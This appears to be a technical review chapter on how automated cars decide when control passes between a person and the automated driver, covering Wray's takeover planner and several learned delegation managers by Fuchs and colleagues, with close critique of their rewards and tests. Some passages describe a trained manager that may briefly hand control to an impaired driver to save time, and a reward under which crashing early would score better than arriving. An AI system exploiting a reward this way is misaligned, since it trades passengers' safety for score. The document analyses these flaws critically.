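Takeover studies could supply some of these probabilities. If takeover times follow the lognormal distribution from earlier with a mean of 3 seconds, 27% of people take over within 2 seconds and 60% within 3. So about 44% of those still not driving after 2 seconds take over in the next second. But the model requires a separate estimate for each message and condition, and most studies report only a group average.

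The penalties determine how long the car keeps trying to transfer control. Each message carries a penalty for the annoyance it causes, and waiting carries a tiny one. The largest penalty is for running out of time without calling off the transfer, and it applies again at every later step. Calling off the transfer early also carries a large penalty, but there is none for doing so when the countdown reaches zero. The best policy will therefore tend to keep trying until the last moment.

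If the person doesn't respond, the car cancels the transfer and pulls over. In Wray's model of the trip, it then stays at the side of the road until the person takes over, because the automated driver cannot start again from there. If the transfer fails and the car hasn't pulled over, the automated driver continues onto a road where it can't drive, and the model treats this as a permanent failure.

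Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always pull over safely, and show that the best plan then never leaves the automated driver in control of a road it can't handle. But a real car can't stop the instant a countdown ends. Braking to a stop from 120 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 6.7 seconds and 111 metres. A designer would have to end the countdown early enough to leave room for the stop, which gives the person less time to respond.

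The takeover model is one part of a larger route planner. At each junction, the planner chooses which road to take and who should drive next. The time it takes to drive that road is the time available for the transfer. The planner simulates many transfers of that length and uses the shares that succeed, fail or end at the roadside as probabilities when it compares routes. It may therefore choose a slower road that gives the person more time to take over. Working out every second of every possible takeover along the route would take far more computation. Even for Pittsburgh, the smallest map Wray used, there would be 387 times as many states.

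In the full version of the 2016 paper, Wray and colleagues tested the planner on real road maps of ten cities. This tested the route planning, but not whether real people respond as assumed. The model also allows control to change hands only if the planner has requested it, so a person cannot take over unprompted.

Another planner in Wray's dissertation can avoid some takeovers. It monitors whether the driver is attentive or distracted and decides whether to use side roads, where only the person can drive. The designer sets a *slack*, the extra travel time the passengers will accept in exchange for more automated driving. If the fastest route takes 30 minutes on average and the slack is 3 minutes, the planner picks the plan that keeps the car in automated mode the longest while averaging no more than 33 minutes. For a distracted driver, that may mean staying on the main road and never requesting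 a takeover.

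## A manager trained to choose between drivers with impaired sensing

Wray's planner relies on the designer to supply probabilities for how a person will respond. *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human–AI Hybrid Systems* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) describes a manager trained without them. It had to learn from the outcomes of simulated trips which of two drivers, one human and one automated, was less likely to crash when fog, darkness or a blocked sensor could impair either of them. It started with no preference for either driver.

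The researchers chose poor visibility because it often appears in crash records. The US government data they cite include 39,690 injury crashes in fog and similar weather from 2016 to 2020, 18,911 of them in the dark. They found no comparable records for automated cars. The study's own results come entirely from simulation, with no human drivers.

### Two junctions and two nearly identical drivers

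The trips take place in CARLO, a two-dimensional simulator that Cao, Bıyık and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020). The simulator shows cars and buildings from above as simple shapes and updates their positions about ten times a second. Fuchs and colleagues built a T-junction and a four-way junction from two-lane roads.

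The managed car follows a fixed route, and the current driver controls only its speed, up to 13.5 m/s (49 km/h) on straight roads and less in turns. The driver slows down on detecting a slower car ahead or a car whose path will cross its own, and lets that car go first. The other cars do not react to the managed car, so only its driver can prevent a collision.

The simulated person and the automated driver make decisions in the same way and differ only in what they can detect. Fuchs and colleagues justify this by arguing that a commercial automated system should drive at least as well as a person. Using the same decision process also makes the results easier to interpret, because a crash should always mean that the driver failed to detect another car.

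### How the simulation impairs a driver's sensing

Each driver has a rectangular sensing region that extends a set distance ahead, behind and to each side. The driver's chance of detecting another car depends on how much of that car is visible inside the region.

A *mask* over part of the region simulates a blocked sensor or a blind spot. If the mask hides half of another car, the chance of detecting that car halves. A small mask at the far edge of the region may make no difference, but a large one in front of the car can hide another vehicle until it is too late to brake.

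For fog, the simulation blends each pixel of the driver's picture with grey. The share of the original picture that remains at a distance of $x$ pixels is

$$f(x) = e^{-x/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\delta}{\ln \gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share the researchers want to remain at distance $\delta$. If half remains at 40 pixels, for example, a quarter remains at 80. The average share over the area of the other car multiplies the chance of detection. A car 80 pixels away with half its area behind a mask would therefore have a detection chance of about 12.5%.

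Darkness works the same way, with black instead of grey, except that a widening area in front of the car stays as bright as in daytime to represent the headlights.

The researchers also made the automated driver blind to a chosen colour. This stands in for two real problems with image recognition: software may merge an object with its background, and a small change in an object's appearance, such as a sticker on a stop sign, may cause the software to misread it. The simulation measures how far the other car's average colour is from the "blind" colour with the formula

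$$d = \sqrt{\left(2+\frac{\bar r}{256}\right)\Delta R^2 + 4\,\Delta G^2 + \left(2+\frac{255-\bar r}{256}\right)\Delta B^2},$$

where $\Delta R$, $\Delta G$ and $\Delta B$ are the differences in red, green and blue, and $\bar r$ is the average of the two red values. It then divides $d$ by the largest possible distance. A detector that is blind to pure red gets a score of 0 for a pure red car and cannot detect it. In fog that leaves half of the original colour, the same car looks greyish pink and its score rises to about 0.32. Fog can therefore make a car easier for a colour-blind detector to recognise, or harder if the blind colour is closer to grey.

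Fuchs and colleagues combined these impairments into five conditions:

- blocked sensors for both drivers
- fog for the person and blocked sensors for the automated driver
- darkness for the person and blocked sensors for the automated driver
- blocked sensors for the person and colour blindness for the automated driver
- fog for both, with colour blindness for the automated driver

In the second condition, the fog has no effect on the automated driver. On a real motorway, the cameras would have trouble too.

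Within each condition, the researchers chose some settings that would let a driver get through the junction alone and others that would make it crash. This gives four pairings: both drivers are safe, only the person is safe, only the automated driver is safe, or neither is.

### One decision, from pictures to a choice of driver

At each step the manager receives two colour pictures from above, one showing what the person can perceive and the other what the automated driver can perceive. Each picture goes through its own *convolutional neural network*, which detects visual patterns such as edges and shapes. This lets the manager learn separately what a dangerous gap looks like in each driver's view.

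The manager joins the two outputs into one list of numbers and adds a few facts about the trip, such as the weather, the light and the distance to the goal. This list goes into the remaining layers of a *deep Q-network*, which estimates the total reward that will follow from each available choice. With $o^H_t$ and $o^M_t$ for the two pictures at step $t$, $c_H$ and $c_M$ for the networks that process them, and $f_t$ for the added facts, the choice is

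$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; v_a\big(c_H(o^H_t),\; c_M(o^M_t),\; f_t\big),$$

where $a$ is either driver and $v_a$ is the estimated reward. Suppose the person's picture shows only grey to the left, while the automated driver's shows a car approaching from there. The network might estimate −150 for the person and −30 for the automated driver, in which case the automated driver gets control. If it already had control, nothing changes. A tenth of a second later the manager chooses again.

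A real car could supply what its own sensors detect, but it would have to infer what the person perceives from signs such as gaze. The manager also receives both views at once. In the example, its input includes the approaching car even though the person can't see it, so a real system with the same information could simply brake.

The inputs Fuchs and colleagues list do not include who is driving now or how recently control changed. Without that information, the network can't distinguish a choice that keeps the current driver from one that causes a handoff, or detect that a handoff would undo one made a moment earlier.

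### One reward for the whole trip

The manager receives no feedback on individual choices. At the end of the trip it gets a single reward,

$$R = \begin{cases} 100 - s - d & \text{if the car reaches the goal,} \\ -100 - s - d & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the number of steps and $d$ is the number of immediate reversals. A reversal is a handoff that the manager undoes at the next step, for example from the person to the automated driver and straight back.

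Fuchs and colleagues used a single reward to avoid building their own knowledge of driving into the training. To reward each choice separately, a designer would need to decide which driver was right in every situation, which is what the manager is meant to learn. A single reward also discourages the manager from collecting points for particular moments at the expense of the whole trip.

The disadvantage is that the reward gives little information about which choice caused a crash. A typical crash in these tests came at about step 84. Two options at each step give more than $10^{25}$ possible sequences of choices up to that point. The network can learn without trying them all because it gives similar estimates for similar pictures. In standard Q-learning, the final reward first corrects the estimate for the last choice. That estimate then helps correct the one before it, so the effect of a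 crash gradually spreads back to earlier choices.

Cao and colleagues faced the same problem with a program that switched an automated car between an aggressive and a timid driving style. Their program kept each style for several steps before choosing again, which left fewer choices per trip and made each collision penalty easier to trace to a decision. Keeping each choice for several steps would also have limited handoffs in Fuchs and colleagues' system, but they let their manager switch at every step.

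The formula makes a crash look 200 points worse than a safe trip, but the real difference is smaller. A safe trip through the T-junction takes about 167 steps and scores −67. A crash at step 84 scores −184, which is only 117 points worse, because the crash ends the trip and saves the remaining steps. (On a long enough trip, that saving would exceed 200 points and crashing would score better than arriving.)

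The penalty for switching is very small. The manager loses one point for an immediate reversal, the same as for a tenth of a second of driving. A handoff that lasts two steps or more carries no penalty, so the manager can avoid losing the point by waiting an extra tenth of a second before switching back.

### Results for the trained manager

The trained manager had no avoidable collisions in any condition at either junction. Its results with blocked sensors, the simplest condition, were as follows.

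| Pairing | T-junction: reward | T-junction: handoffs | Four-way junction: reward | Four-way junction: handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −67.1 | 6.1 | −25.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the person safe | −67.0 | 1.0 | −25.0 | 3.0 |
| Only the automated driver safe | −69.0 | 6.0 | −20.0 | 5.0 |
| Neither safe | −184.0 | 6.0 | −184.0 | 0.0 |

*Averages per trip. Handoffs exclude immediate reversals.*

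The manager's rewards were about as high as possible. Fuchs and colleagues estimate the best possible scores at around −65 for the T-junction and −25 for the four-way junction, where the trip is shorter. The manager did about as well when only one driver was safe as when both were.

Some results are good evidence that the manager identified the safer driver. At the four-way junction with fog for the person, it made no handoffs when only the automated driver was safe, so it must have chosen that driver at the start and kept it. When only the person was safe, it made two handoffs and again avoided a crash. A manager that always used the same driver would have crashed in one of these pairings.

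The evidence is weaker at the T-junction, where the manager sometimes switched very often.

| Condition at the T-junction | Only the person safe | Only the automated driver safe | Both safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sensors for both | 1.0 (0.0) | 6.0 (2.0) | 6.1 (0.1) |
| Fog / blocked sensors | 10.2 (1.6) | 10.8 (3.4) | 4.6 (0.3) |
| Darkness / blocked sensors | 14.0 (3.0) | 17.9 (2.4) | 22.0 (2.0) |
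| Blocked sensors / colour blindness | 4.1 (0.0) | 12.1 (3.1) | 7.1 (2.0) |
| Fog / fog and colour blindness | 21.5 (8.6) | 25.4 (11.9) | 30.6 (16.5) |

*Average handoffs per trip, with immediate reversals in brackets. The person's impairment comes first.*

None of these handoffs was necessary. Each driver's sensing settings stay the same for the whole trip, so the manager only needs to pick a safe driver at the start and keep it. When both are safe, it can pick either. Yet in the case with fog for both drivers, where both were safe, it made 30.6 handoffs in a trip of about 17 seconds, roughly one every 0.6 seconds, as well as 16.5 reversals.

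One explanation is that the manager couldn't tell the drivers apart and hedged by switching between them. If control changes every few steps, a driver that can detect the other car will probably be in charge for some of the approach and will slow down. The car can then avoid a crash even if the manager hasn't recognised which driver is safe. The reported measures don't show how long each driver was in control, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

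The manager may also have switched drivers to save time. At the four-way junction with blocked sensors, its score was five points better when only the automated driver was safe than when both were. It may have briefly used the impaired person, who wouldn't slow down for a car they didn't detect. The reward would encourage this, since every step saved is worth a point.

Fuchs and colleagues also repeated the fog and darkness conditions with random errors in the manager's view of how severe the fog or darkness was. There were still no avoidable collisions. The researchers expected the errors to make the manager less certain and so increase handoffs. In fog, handoffs increased in all six combinations of junction and driver pairing that included at least one safe driver. In darkness, handoffs fell in five of the six, which the researchers don't explain.

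In later work, the three researchers tried to reduce unnecessary handoffs. The manager in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) learns to make fewer of them, and the one in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) steps in only when the team breaks a set constraint.

### When an unavoidable crash did not happen

At the four-way junction in darkness, the manager sometimes got the car through even when neither driver was supposed to be able to. Its average reward for this pairing was −118.4. If a crash scores about −184 and a safe trip about −25, the car must have arrived safely on around 40% of trips.

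Fuchs and colleagues discuss a similar result at the T-junction, in fog and with errors in the manager's view. They suggest that the cars missed each other by luck. The cars collide only if they reach the same point at the same time, and a manager with a distorted view may change its car's speed enough to prevent that.

Alternatively, the two drivers may have had different blind spots, so switching between them let the car detect something that either driver would have missed alone. Cao and colleagues proved that random switching can outperform any single driving style, provided every style does badly enough alone. In either case, "neither safe" means only that each driver would crash if it drove the whole way.

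### The comparison with random choice

To show that the training had helped, Fuchs and colleagues compared their manager with one that chose a driver at random and had to keep it for 10 to 40 steps, or about one to four seconds. When sensors were blocked, the random manager had the following numbers of avoidable collisions.

| Steps between choices | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
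| T-junction, only the person safe | 4 | 17 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 26 | 8 |
| T-junction, only the automated driver safe | 9 | 11 | 23 | 10 | 24 | 26 | 24 |
| Four-way junction, only the person safe | 3 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| Four-way junction, only the automated driver safe | 1 | 10 | 17 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 26 |

The highest number of collisions in any condition was 26. The researchers do not say how many test trips they ran, but the rewards imply about 50 for each combination of condition, junction and pairing. For example, one entry in the table lists 18 collisions and an average reward of −81.1. Since a crash scored −184 and a safe trip −25, about 35% of those trips must have ended in a crash, which makes 51 trips.

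At worst, the random manager crashed on about half of its trips, as it would if a coin toss had decided who was driving at the crucial moment. When it chose more often, the safe driver had more chances to take control in time. The crash rate rises and falls unevenly because the result also depends on whether a new choice comes just before that moment or just after it.

Fifty trips is such a small sample that even if the true crash rate were almost 6%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no crashes. The trips may not be 50 separate tests either, because the trained manager's reward hardly varied between trips with blocked sensors. Repeating almost the same trip 50 times is weak evidence about other situations. The researchers also trained and tested the manager at the same two junctions, so the results don't show how it would do at others.

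The random manager is a weak baseline, and limiting how often it could choose made it weaker. Fuchs and colleagues did not let it choose at every step because it could then often get through by chance, which they considered an unfair advantage. Their trained manager could choose at every step, so some of its success may come from the freedom to switch quickly. Even with one choice per second, the random manager had no avoidable collisions in two of the combinations at the four-way junction.

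The researchers report that the trained manager's rewards were up to 127% better at the T-junction and 390% better at the four-way junction. These figures appear to compare the trained manager with blocked sensors to the random manager in fog. When both managers face the same condition, the largest gaps are about 145% and 465%, so the mismatch didn't exaggerate the benefit. But percentages are a poor measure because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. If the bonus for arriving were 125 instead of 100, a typical trip through the four-way junction would score 0 and the percentage would be infinite. In points, the largest gap under the same condition is just over 100 at both junctions.

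A higher reward doesn't always mean fewer crashes either. At the T-junction where both drivers had fog and only the automated driver was safe, the trained manager averaged −93.6 with no avoidable collisions. A random manager that chose every 15 steps averaged −89.4 with ten avoidable collisions. The difference in reward could be chance, but ten crashes in about 50 trips should have made the random manager score far worse. The trained manager lost about 12 points to reversals, and its rewards varied so much that some trips must have been very slow or ended short of the goal.

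A more demanding test would compare the manager with a simple rule, such as choosing the driver with the clearest view of the junction at the start and keeping that driver throughout. If the rule also avoided every crash, with no handoffs, there would be little reason to train a network for this task.

### A person who is always ready

The simulation differs most from a real car in that both drivers are always alert and can take control instantly, so $q$ in the break-even rule is zero. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that frequent handoffs would tire and unsettle a real person and could cause errors while control changes, but the simulated person drives equally well no matter how many handoffs occur.

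In the BMW simulator study by Gold and colleagues, people given 5 seconds' notice took about 2 seconds to start braking, or 20 steps in CARLO. With a crash due at step 84, a person would need control by about step 64 just to start braking before the impact, and earlier to slow down enough. The simulated human driver can start braking on the next step. A manager that switches every 0.6 seconds would often take control back before a real person had looked at the road.

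The simulation also leaves out most of what can go wrong in driving. No driver in it can steer badly, drift out of the lane, misjudge another car's speed or brake too hard. Some of these errors are likely just after a takeover, but the manager never encounters them during training. Fuchs and colleagues suggest more realistic simulators, longer routes and junctions with traffic lights as next steps, though they aren't sure more realism would better test the delegation itself.

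Finally, the manager can't slow down or stop the car, so when neither driver is safe, it can only choose which one continues towards the junction. Every crash in this simulation happens because a driver fails to detect another car in time, and waiting for that car to pass would prevent it. Under the existing reward, a five-second wait would lose 50 points, compared with 117 or 159 for a crash. Adding "wait" as a third choice would need only one more output from the network, and the trips with two unsafe drivers would then test whether the manager can identify when neither should continue.

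## Managers that act only when a safety limit is crossed

A manager that chooses a driver ten times a second can make many needless handoffs, as the one in the sensing-failure study did. Every extra choice also makes it harder to trace the cause of a crash.

In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs and colleagues tried a manager that picks a driver at the start of the trip. That driver keeps control until the car goes too fast, gets too close to another vehicle or crashes. If the trip isn't over, the manager then chooses again, and it may choose the same driver.

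Keeping the current driver by default prevents many unnecessary switches. A person who takes over in fog keeps driving after it clears, until the car next breaks a limit. But the manager can't switch before a limit is crossed. In the earlier fog example, the best place to hand over was a kilometre before the fog, where the car would have been well within its limits.

### What triggers a choice

After each step of a tenth of a second, a function called $\beta$ determines whether the manager should act:

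$$\beta(s, d_s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ breaks a limit and } d_s = 0, \text{ or if the trip has ended,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the state of the road, and $d_s$ is 1 if the manager has already made a choice at this step. Choosing a driver doesn't move the car, so without $d_s$ the same violation would trigger one choice after another and the trip would never continue.

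However, $d_s$ covers only the current step. If the car is still too close to another vehicle a tenth of a second later, $\beta$ is 1 again. As printed, the formula lets the manager choose 20 times during a two-second violation, so the manager could still switch rapidly when the car is in the most danger.

The manager observes the road only at the start, at each violation and at the end. It doesn't observe the driver's actions in between or the driver's goals. It still needs a way to tell the drivers apart, and Fuchs and colleagues assume it can use conditions such as the weather, the time of day and blocked sensors to estimate what each driver can perceive.

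The trigger depends on the manager's view of the road, so the manager can respond to a car that the current driver hasn't detected. In a real car, though, the manager would probably use the same sensors as the automated driver and wouldn't respond to a lorry that those sensors missed.

### Learning from stretches of different lengths

The time between two choices might be half a second or the whole trip. To handle this, the researchers treat each stretch as an *absorbing Markov chain*, a random process that continues until it reaches a state it can't leave. Here, those states are the violations and the end of the trip. Let $Q$ contain the probabilities of moving between ordinary states in one step with a given driver, and $R$ the probabilities of moving from an ordinary state to one that ends the stretch. The probabilities of each possible ending are then

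$$B = (I - Q)^{-1}R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose that when the person is driving, each step has a 97% chance of being uneventful, a 2% chance of breaking the distance limit and a 1% chance of reaching the goal. With only one ordinary state, $(I-Q)^{-1}$ is $1/0.03$, or about 33, which is the average number of steps in the stretch. Multiplying this by 2% and 1% gives a two-thirds chance that the stretch ends in a violation and a one-third chance that it ends at the goal. If the automated driver's corresponding chances are 98%, 0.5% and 1.5%, its stretches last 50 steps on average, and only a quarter end in a violation.

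The manager then needs to know how good each ending is. If $b^{d}_{jk}$ is the chance that driver $d$, starting in state $s_j$, ends the stretch in state $s_k$, the value of the best choice is

$$V^*(s_j) = \max_d \sum_k b^{d}_{jk}\left[R_M + \gamma V^*(s_k)\right],$$

where $R_M$ is the manager's reward and $\gamma$ is the discount. In the example, let reaching the goal be worth 1 and continuing after a violation be worth 0.4, with no discount. Choosing the person is worth about 0.6 and choosing the automated driver 0.85. The manager doesn't have to know the probabilities in advance, because it can learn these values from the stretches it experiences.

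The discount applies once per choice, however long the stretch lasts. The next violation therefore counts the same whether it comes after three seconds or three minutes.

Fuchs and colleagues prove that standard learning methods will find the best policy if the number of states is finite and the reward for a stretch depends only on its start, its end and the driver. Neither condition holds in their driving tests, where positions and speeds vary continuously and the reward depends on the whole trip, so the evidence there comes from the test results, not the proof.

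### What each violation costs

At the end of a trip, the manager receives

$$R = \mathbb{1}\{\text{goal reached}\} - \tanh\Big(\delta \sum_x \rho_x c_x\Big).$$

The first term is 1 if the car reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't. For each kind of violation $x$, $\rho_x$ is how often it happened and $c_x$ is its weight, which is 5 for speed, 20 for distance and 75 for a collision. The hyperbolic tangent $\tanh$ keeps the total penalty between 0 and 1, which makes training more stable. The constant $\delta$ controls how quickly the penalty approaches 1.

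The researchers set $\delta$ to 300, which would make the three costs almost irrelevant. If the car exceeds the speed limit in one of 100 steps, the penalty is $\tanh(300 \times 0.01 \times 5) = \tanh(15)$, which is almost exactly 1. Getting too close to another car in one step would give almost the same penalty, so any trip that reached the goal with even one violation would score about 0. Dividing the number of violations by 300 instead would give penalties of about 0.02 for speeding once, 0.07 for getting too close once and 0.24 for a collision. This seems closer to what the researchers intended, so the formula may contain a misprint.

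This reward has no penalty for each step, unlike the one in the sensing-failure study. The manager therefore has no direct incentive to save time by choosing a driver who fails to slow down, as long as the car arrives within the time limit.

### The driving tests

Fuchs and colleagues tested the manager in the same two-dimensional simulator, at a four-way junction without traffic lights. The managed car had to turn left, turn right or go straight on while two other cars crossed the junction. Those cars avoided the managed car only when they were following it. As before, a program stood in for the human driver, and both drivers controlled only the car's speed.

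The manager trained first on trips with each driver alone, then on trips with random choices of driver, and finally on trips where it made the choices itself. The researchers compared it with each driver alone and with a manager that chose at random after each violation. Each result is the share of 250 test trips in which the car reached its goal within the time limit and without a collision. With that many trips, the sampling error is at most about 6 percentage points either way.

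| Person | Automated driver | Managed trips completed, compared with the better driver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detects no other cars | No impairment | About the same |
| Darkness | No impairment | About the same |
| Fog | No impairment | About the same |
| No impairment | Colour blindness | About the same |
| Darkness | Colour blindness | From about the same to 175% more |
| Darkness | Fog | More |

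In the first four pairings, the manager adds little because one driver has no sensing problem, so the best it can do is identify that driver and keep choosing it. The manager learned to do this whether the unimpaired driver was the person or the automated system, as the chart labels in an earlier version of the paper, Fuchs (2024), show. But a designer who already knew which driver was unimpaired wouldn't need a manager.

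The gains came when both drivers had weaknesses. For example, when darkness limited the person and colour blindness limited the automated driver, the person's headlights could reveal a car of the colour that the automated driver missed. The researchers suggest that the manager may have relied on the automated driver until a car of that colour entered the headlights, and then switched to the person.

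The abstract gives the best result as about 187% of the best single driver's performance, which would be 1.87 times as many completed trips. For left turns, however, the results section reports an increase of over 175% compared with the better driver alone and 187% compared with the random manager. For right turns, the increases were 54% over the better driver and 110% over the random manager. The abstract's 187% therefore seems to come from the left-turn comparison with the random manager. If the results section is right, the managed team completed about 2.75 times as many left turns as the better driver did alone.

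These are large gains from a low starting point. Completion can't exceed 100%, so an increase of 175% means the better driver completed at most 36% of left turns alone. The result is good evidence that a manager can combine two poor drivers with different weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how much a manager would help two drivers who rarely fail. It also counts both collisions and trips that ran out of time as failures, so it doesn't show that crashes fell.

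Better sensing sometimes made a driver perform worse. When driving alone, the simulated person completed fewer left turns when the darkness was less severe. The researchers think the person detected a less important car, slowed down for it and then met the more important one. A manager that simply chose the driver with the clearer view could make a mistake in this situation.

The tests show little about whether the new method reduces switching. The paper gives the number of interventions only for the person who detects no other cars, and there the manager triggered about as many as the automated driver would have alone. It omits the counts for the other pairings because they were similar. An intervention also doesn't always lead to a handoff, because the manager can keep the current driver. The left-turn gains probably depended on changing drivers at the right moment, but the number of handoffs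 this took is unknown.

### Drivers with different abilities and costs

The triggered manager receives no penalty for using either driver. An earlier model, in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023), included such a penalty and also let the drivers differ in what they could do. Each driver moves one, two or three cells at a time through a grid of open cells and walls. The manager chooses a driver again after every move but can't interrupt a move, so a three-cell driver covers ground quickly but may hit a wall in a narrow passage. The drivers also differ in how often they move in the wrong direction by mistake.

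The penalty for each move that doesn't reach the goal is 1 point plus a usage cost for the driver. In one set of tests, the usage costs were 1, 4 and 7 for the one-, two- and three-cell drivers, so the penalty for crossing six open cells was 12 points with the one-cell driver and 16 with the three-cell driver. Reversing the usage costs changed these penalties to 48 and 4 points, respectively. In a car, a usage cost could represent the effort of driving, much like the control cost in the model by Balazadeh and colleagues.

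This model discounts a move of $k$ cells by $\gamma^k$, so longer moves count as taking more time. The triggered manager dropped both this discounting and the usage costs.

The trained manager earned higher rewards than a manager that chose drivers at random. Its rewards were highest when the drivers made few errors, and varied more with error-prone drivers. Random choice was the only comparison, and a rule that always picked the driver with the smaller penalty might also beat that.

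### What "risk-averse" means

In finance, a risk-averse investor might accept a lower average return to avoid a small chance of a large loss. Fuchs and colleagues use the term differently in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*. Their measure of risk is the distance to the nearest "failure" cell on a grid, counted in horizontal and vertical steps:

$$\delta(s_1, s_2) = |x_1 - x_2| + |y_1 - y_2|.$$

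The risk measure doesn't include the probability of failure, so a cell two steps from failure gets the same risk whether the driver is heading towards the failure cell or away from it, and whether the driver makes errors often or never.

The manager intervenes when this distance falls to a limit between 0 and 3. A higher limit makes the manager more cautious, because drivers trigger interventions further from danger. Each intervention reduces the manager's reward, so it should prefer a driver who keeps well away from failure cells. Each driver's own level of caution comes from penalties in training, which the manager never observes.

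In a maze, for example, a cautious driver takes 18 steps to the goal and stays more than two cells from any failure cell. A bolder driver takes 14 steps but passes next to a failure cell, which triggers one intervention when the limit is 1. A trip's score is its steps plus its interventions, and lower is better, so the bolder route scores 15 and the cautious one 18. The manager's reward doesn't count steps, so the cautious route should earn more reward despite its worse score.

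The researchers compared the manager's score with the best (lowest) possible score on three grids, using six pairs of drivers and four limits, with 50 trips for each combination. The manager matched the best score in 38 of the 72 combinations and was never more than 3 points above it. In the maze, some pairs scored 17 when the best was 14, because neither driver would take the short route and the manager could not make them.

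Some gaps seem to come from the manager's choices. On a grid with a diagonal path between failure cells, pairs of cautious drivers had a perfect score of 8 with a limit of 1. Replacing one of them with a driver that had no aversion to danger worsened the score to about 9.5. The manager would probably have done better to keep the cautious driver for the whole trip.

Every driver in these tests reached the goal on every trip, so the manager had no failures to prevent. The results show how efficiently it chose between drivers that were already safe.

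### When the limit comes too late

A limit is useful only if the next driver has time to act after the car crosses it. In the driving tests, the drivers aim to stay at least 10 m from other vehicles, and the manager's limits are similar. The car's top speed is 9.5 m/s and its strongest braking is 1.8 m/s². Stopping from speed $v$ with braking $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, so the car needs about 25 m to stop from top speed. If the manager first acts when the car is at top speed and 10 m from a stationary vehicle, the car will hit it at about 27 km/h even under full braking, no matter who drives.

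The manager can still prevent many crashes at the junction because the car often only has to slow down enough to let another car pass. It also helps that the simulated drivers brake at once. At 9.5 m/s, a real person would reach the stationary car in just over 1 second, but people in the BMW simulator took about twice that long to start braking.

The difference between current distance and predicted risk is much larger on a motorway. Suppose the automated driver is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a lorry 200 m ahead is moving at 10 m/s, so the gap closes at 20 m/s. A person braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m of gap to slow to the lorry's speed. If the manager requests a takeover when the gap falls to 50 m, the person has half a second to start braking. Someone who needs 3 seconds will not brake in time, because the car will hit the lorry after 2.5 seconds.

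A predictive limit works backwards from the time the person needs. With closing speed $v_c$, lead time $L$ and braking $a$, the manager must request the takeover when the gap is still at least

$$g = v_c L + \frac{v_c^2}{2a}.$$

For a lead time of 3 seconds, the request has to come at 60 m plus 40 m, or 100 m. The required gap depends heavily on the lorry's speed.

| Lorry's speed | Closing speed | Lead time if the limit is 50 m | Gap needed for a 3-second lead time |
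|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m/s | 2 m/s | 24.8 s | 6.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 100 m |
| Stopped | 30 m/s | None: already too late to stop | 180 m |

*The automated driver is travelling at 30 m/s. The gaps leave no margin for error.*

No fixed distance works well for all three. A limit of 180 m would give enough time to stop for a stationary lorry, but it would also trigger a choice for almost every vehicle ahead in the lane. The predictive limit can distinguish these situations because it uses the closing speed.

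The distance at which the system requests a takeover should also depend on the driver. In the earlier estimate, with an average takeover time of 3 seconds, one person in 20 took more than 5.9 seconds. For that person, the request would have to come at 158 m for the moving lorry and 267 m for the stopped one.

Fog makes both methods less effective, because the car can't react to a lorry it hasn't detected. If the sensors can detect a stopped lorry only 80 m away, the car must be travelling at 17 m/s (61 km/h) or less to give the person 3 seconds and still stop in time. At 30 m/s, no choice of safety limit would help, so the car must slow down before it detects any particular danger.

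### Predictions that can be wrong

The 100 m limit assumes that the lorry keeps moving at 10 m/s. If the lorry brakes at 5 m/s² just after the takeover request, it stops within 10 m. The car needs 180 m to stop, including the distance it covers in the person's 3 seconds, but has only 110 m. It will hit the lorry at about 95 km/h, even though the request came exactly at the 100 m limit.

A designer can plan for this by assuming that other vehicles will brake hard, but the system will then request takeovers earlier, and more of them will be unnecessary. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a mathematical method for calculating the states from which a car can still avoid a collision, but exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) therefore uses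 driving data and reinforcement learning to approximate those states. Its system adjusts how much control the person and the software have, based on what the driver intends and whether a collision is still avoidable. The paper states that the system's constraints guarantee safety, but the approximation is learned, so any guarantee depends on its accuracy.

*Safety with Agency* (2025) tests a related method in a racing simulator. Software uses a learned estimate of future safety to decide when to intervene in a person's driving. The method doesn't need a model of how the car moves, which the game doesn't provide. The paper reports that the method made driving much safer while preserving the driver's sense of control.

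*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a framework in CARLA, a three-dimensional simulator that Fuchs and colleagues recommended as a next step for their own manager. The framework did better than earlier methods that learn from human intervention, both in normal driving and when the researchers disrupted the car's systems. Its design is separate from the triggered manager's, so these results don't show how that manager would perform in CARLA.

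In the racing simulator, a short-range limit can work well because the software steps in while a person is already driving, and the car can respond without waiting for anyone to look up from a screen. When a person has to take over from the software, the same limit may be crossed seconds too late, so a car could use a predictive limit to request the takeover and keep the short-range one for automatic braking.

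## How large the penalty for a collision has to be

A safety limit can determine when a manager acts, but its reward determines which driver it learns to choose. The *collision penalty* in that reward sets how much driving time a crash is worth. If a crash subtracts 100 points and each second of driving subtracts 10, a manager that learns well will accept an extra crash whenever that saves more than ten seconds. Only the ratio between the penalties matters, so multiplying every number in the reward by 1,000 leaves the best policy unchanged.

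### The price of a crash in seconds

In the simulated sensing-failure study, the manager that Fuchs and colleagues trained scored 100 − *s* for reaching the goal and −100 − *s* for a crash, where *s* is the number of steps. With *n* steps left, arriving safely is worth 100 − *n* points and crashing at once is worth −100, ignoring discounting and the small penalty for immediate reversals. Crashing therefore scores better whenever more than 200 steps, or about 20 seconds, remain. On a five-minute trip, the manager could raise its score from −2,900 to about −100 by crashing immediately.

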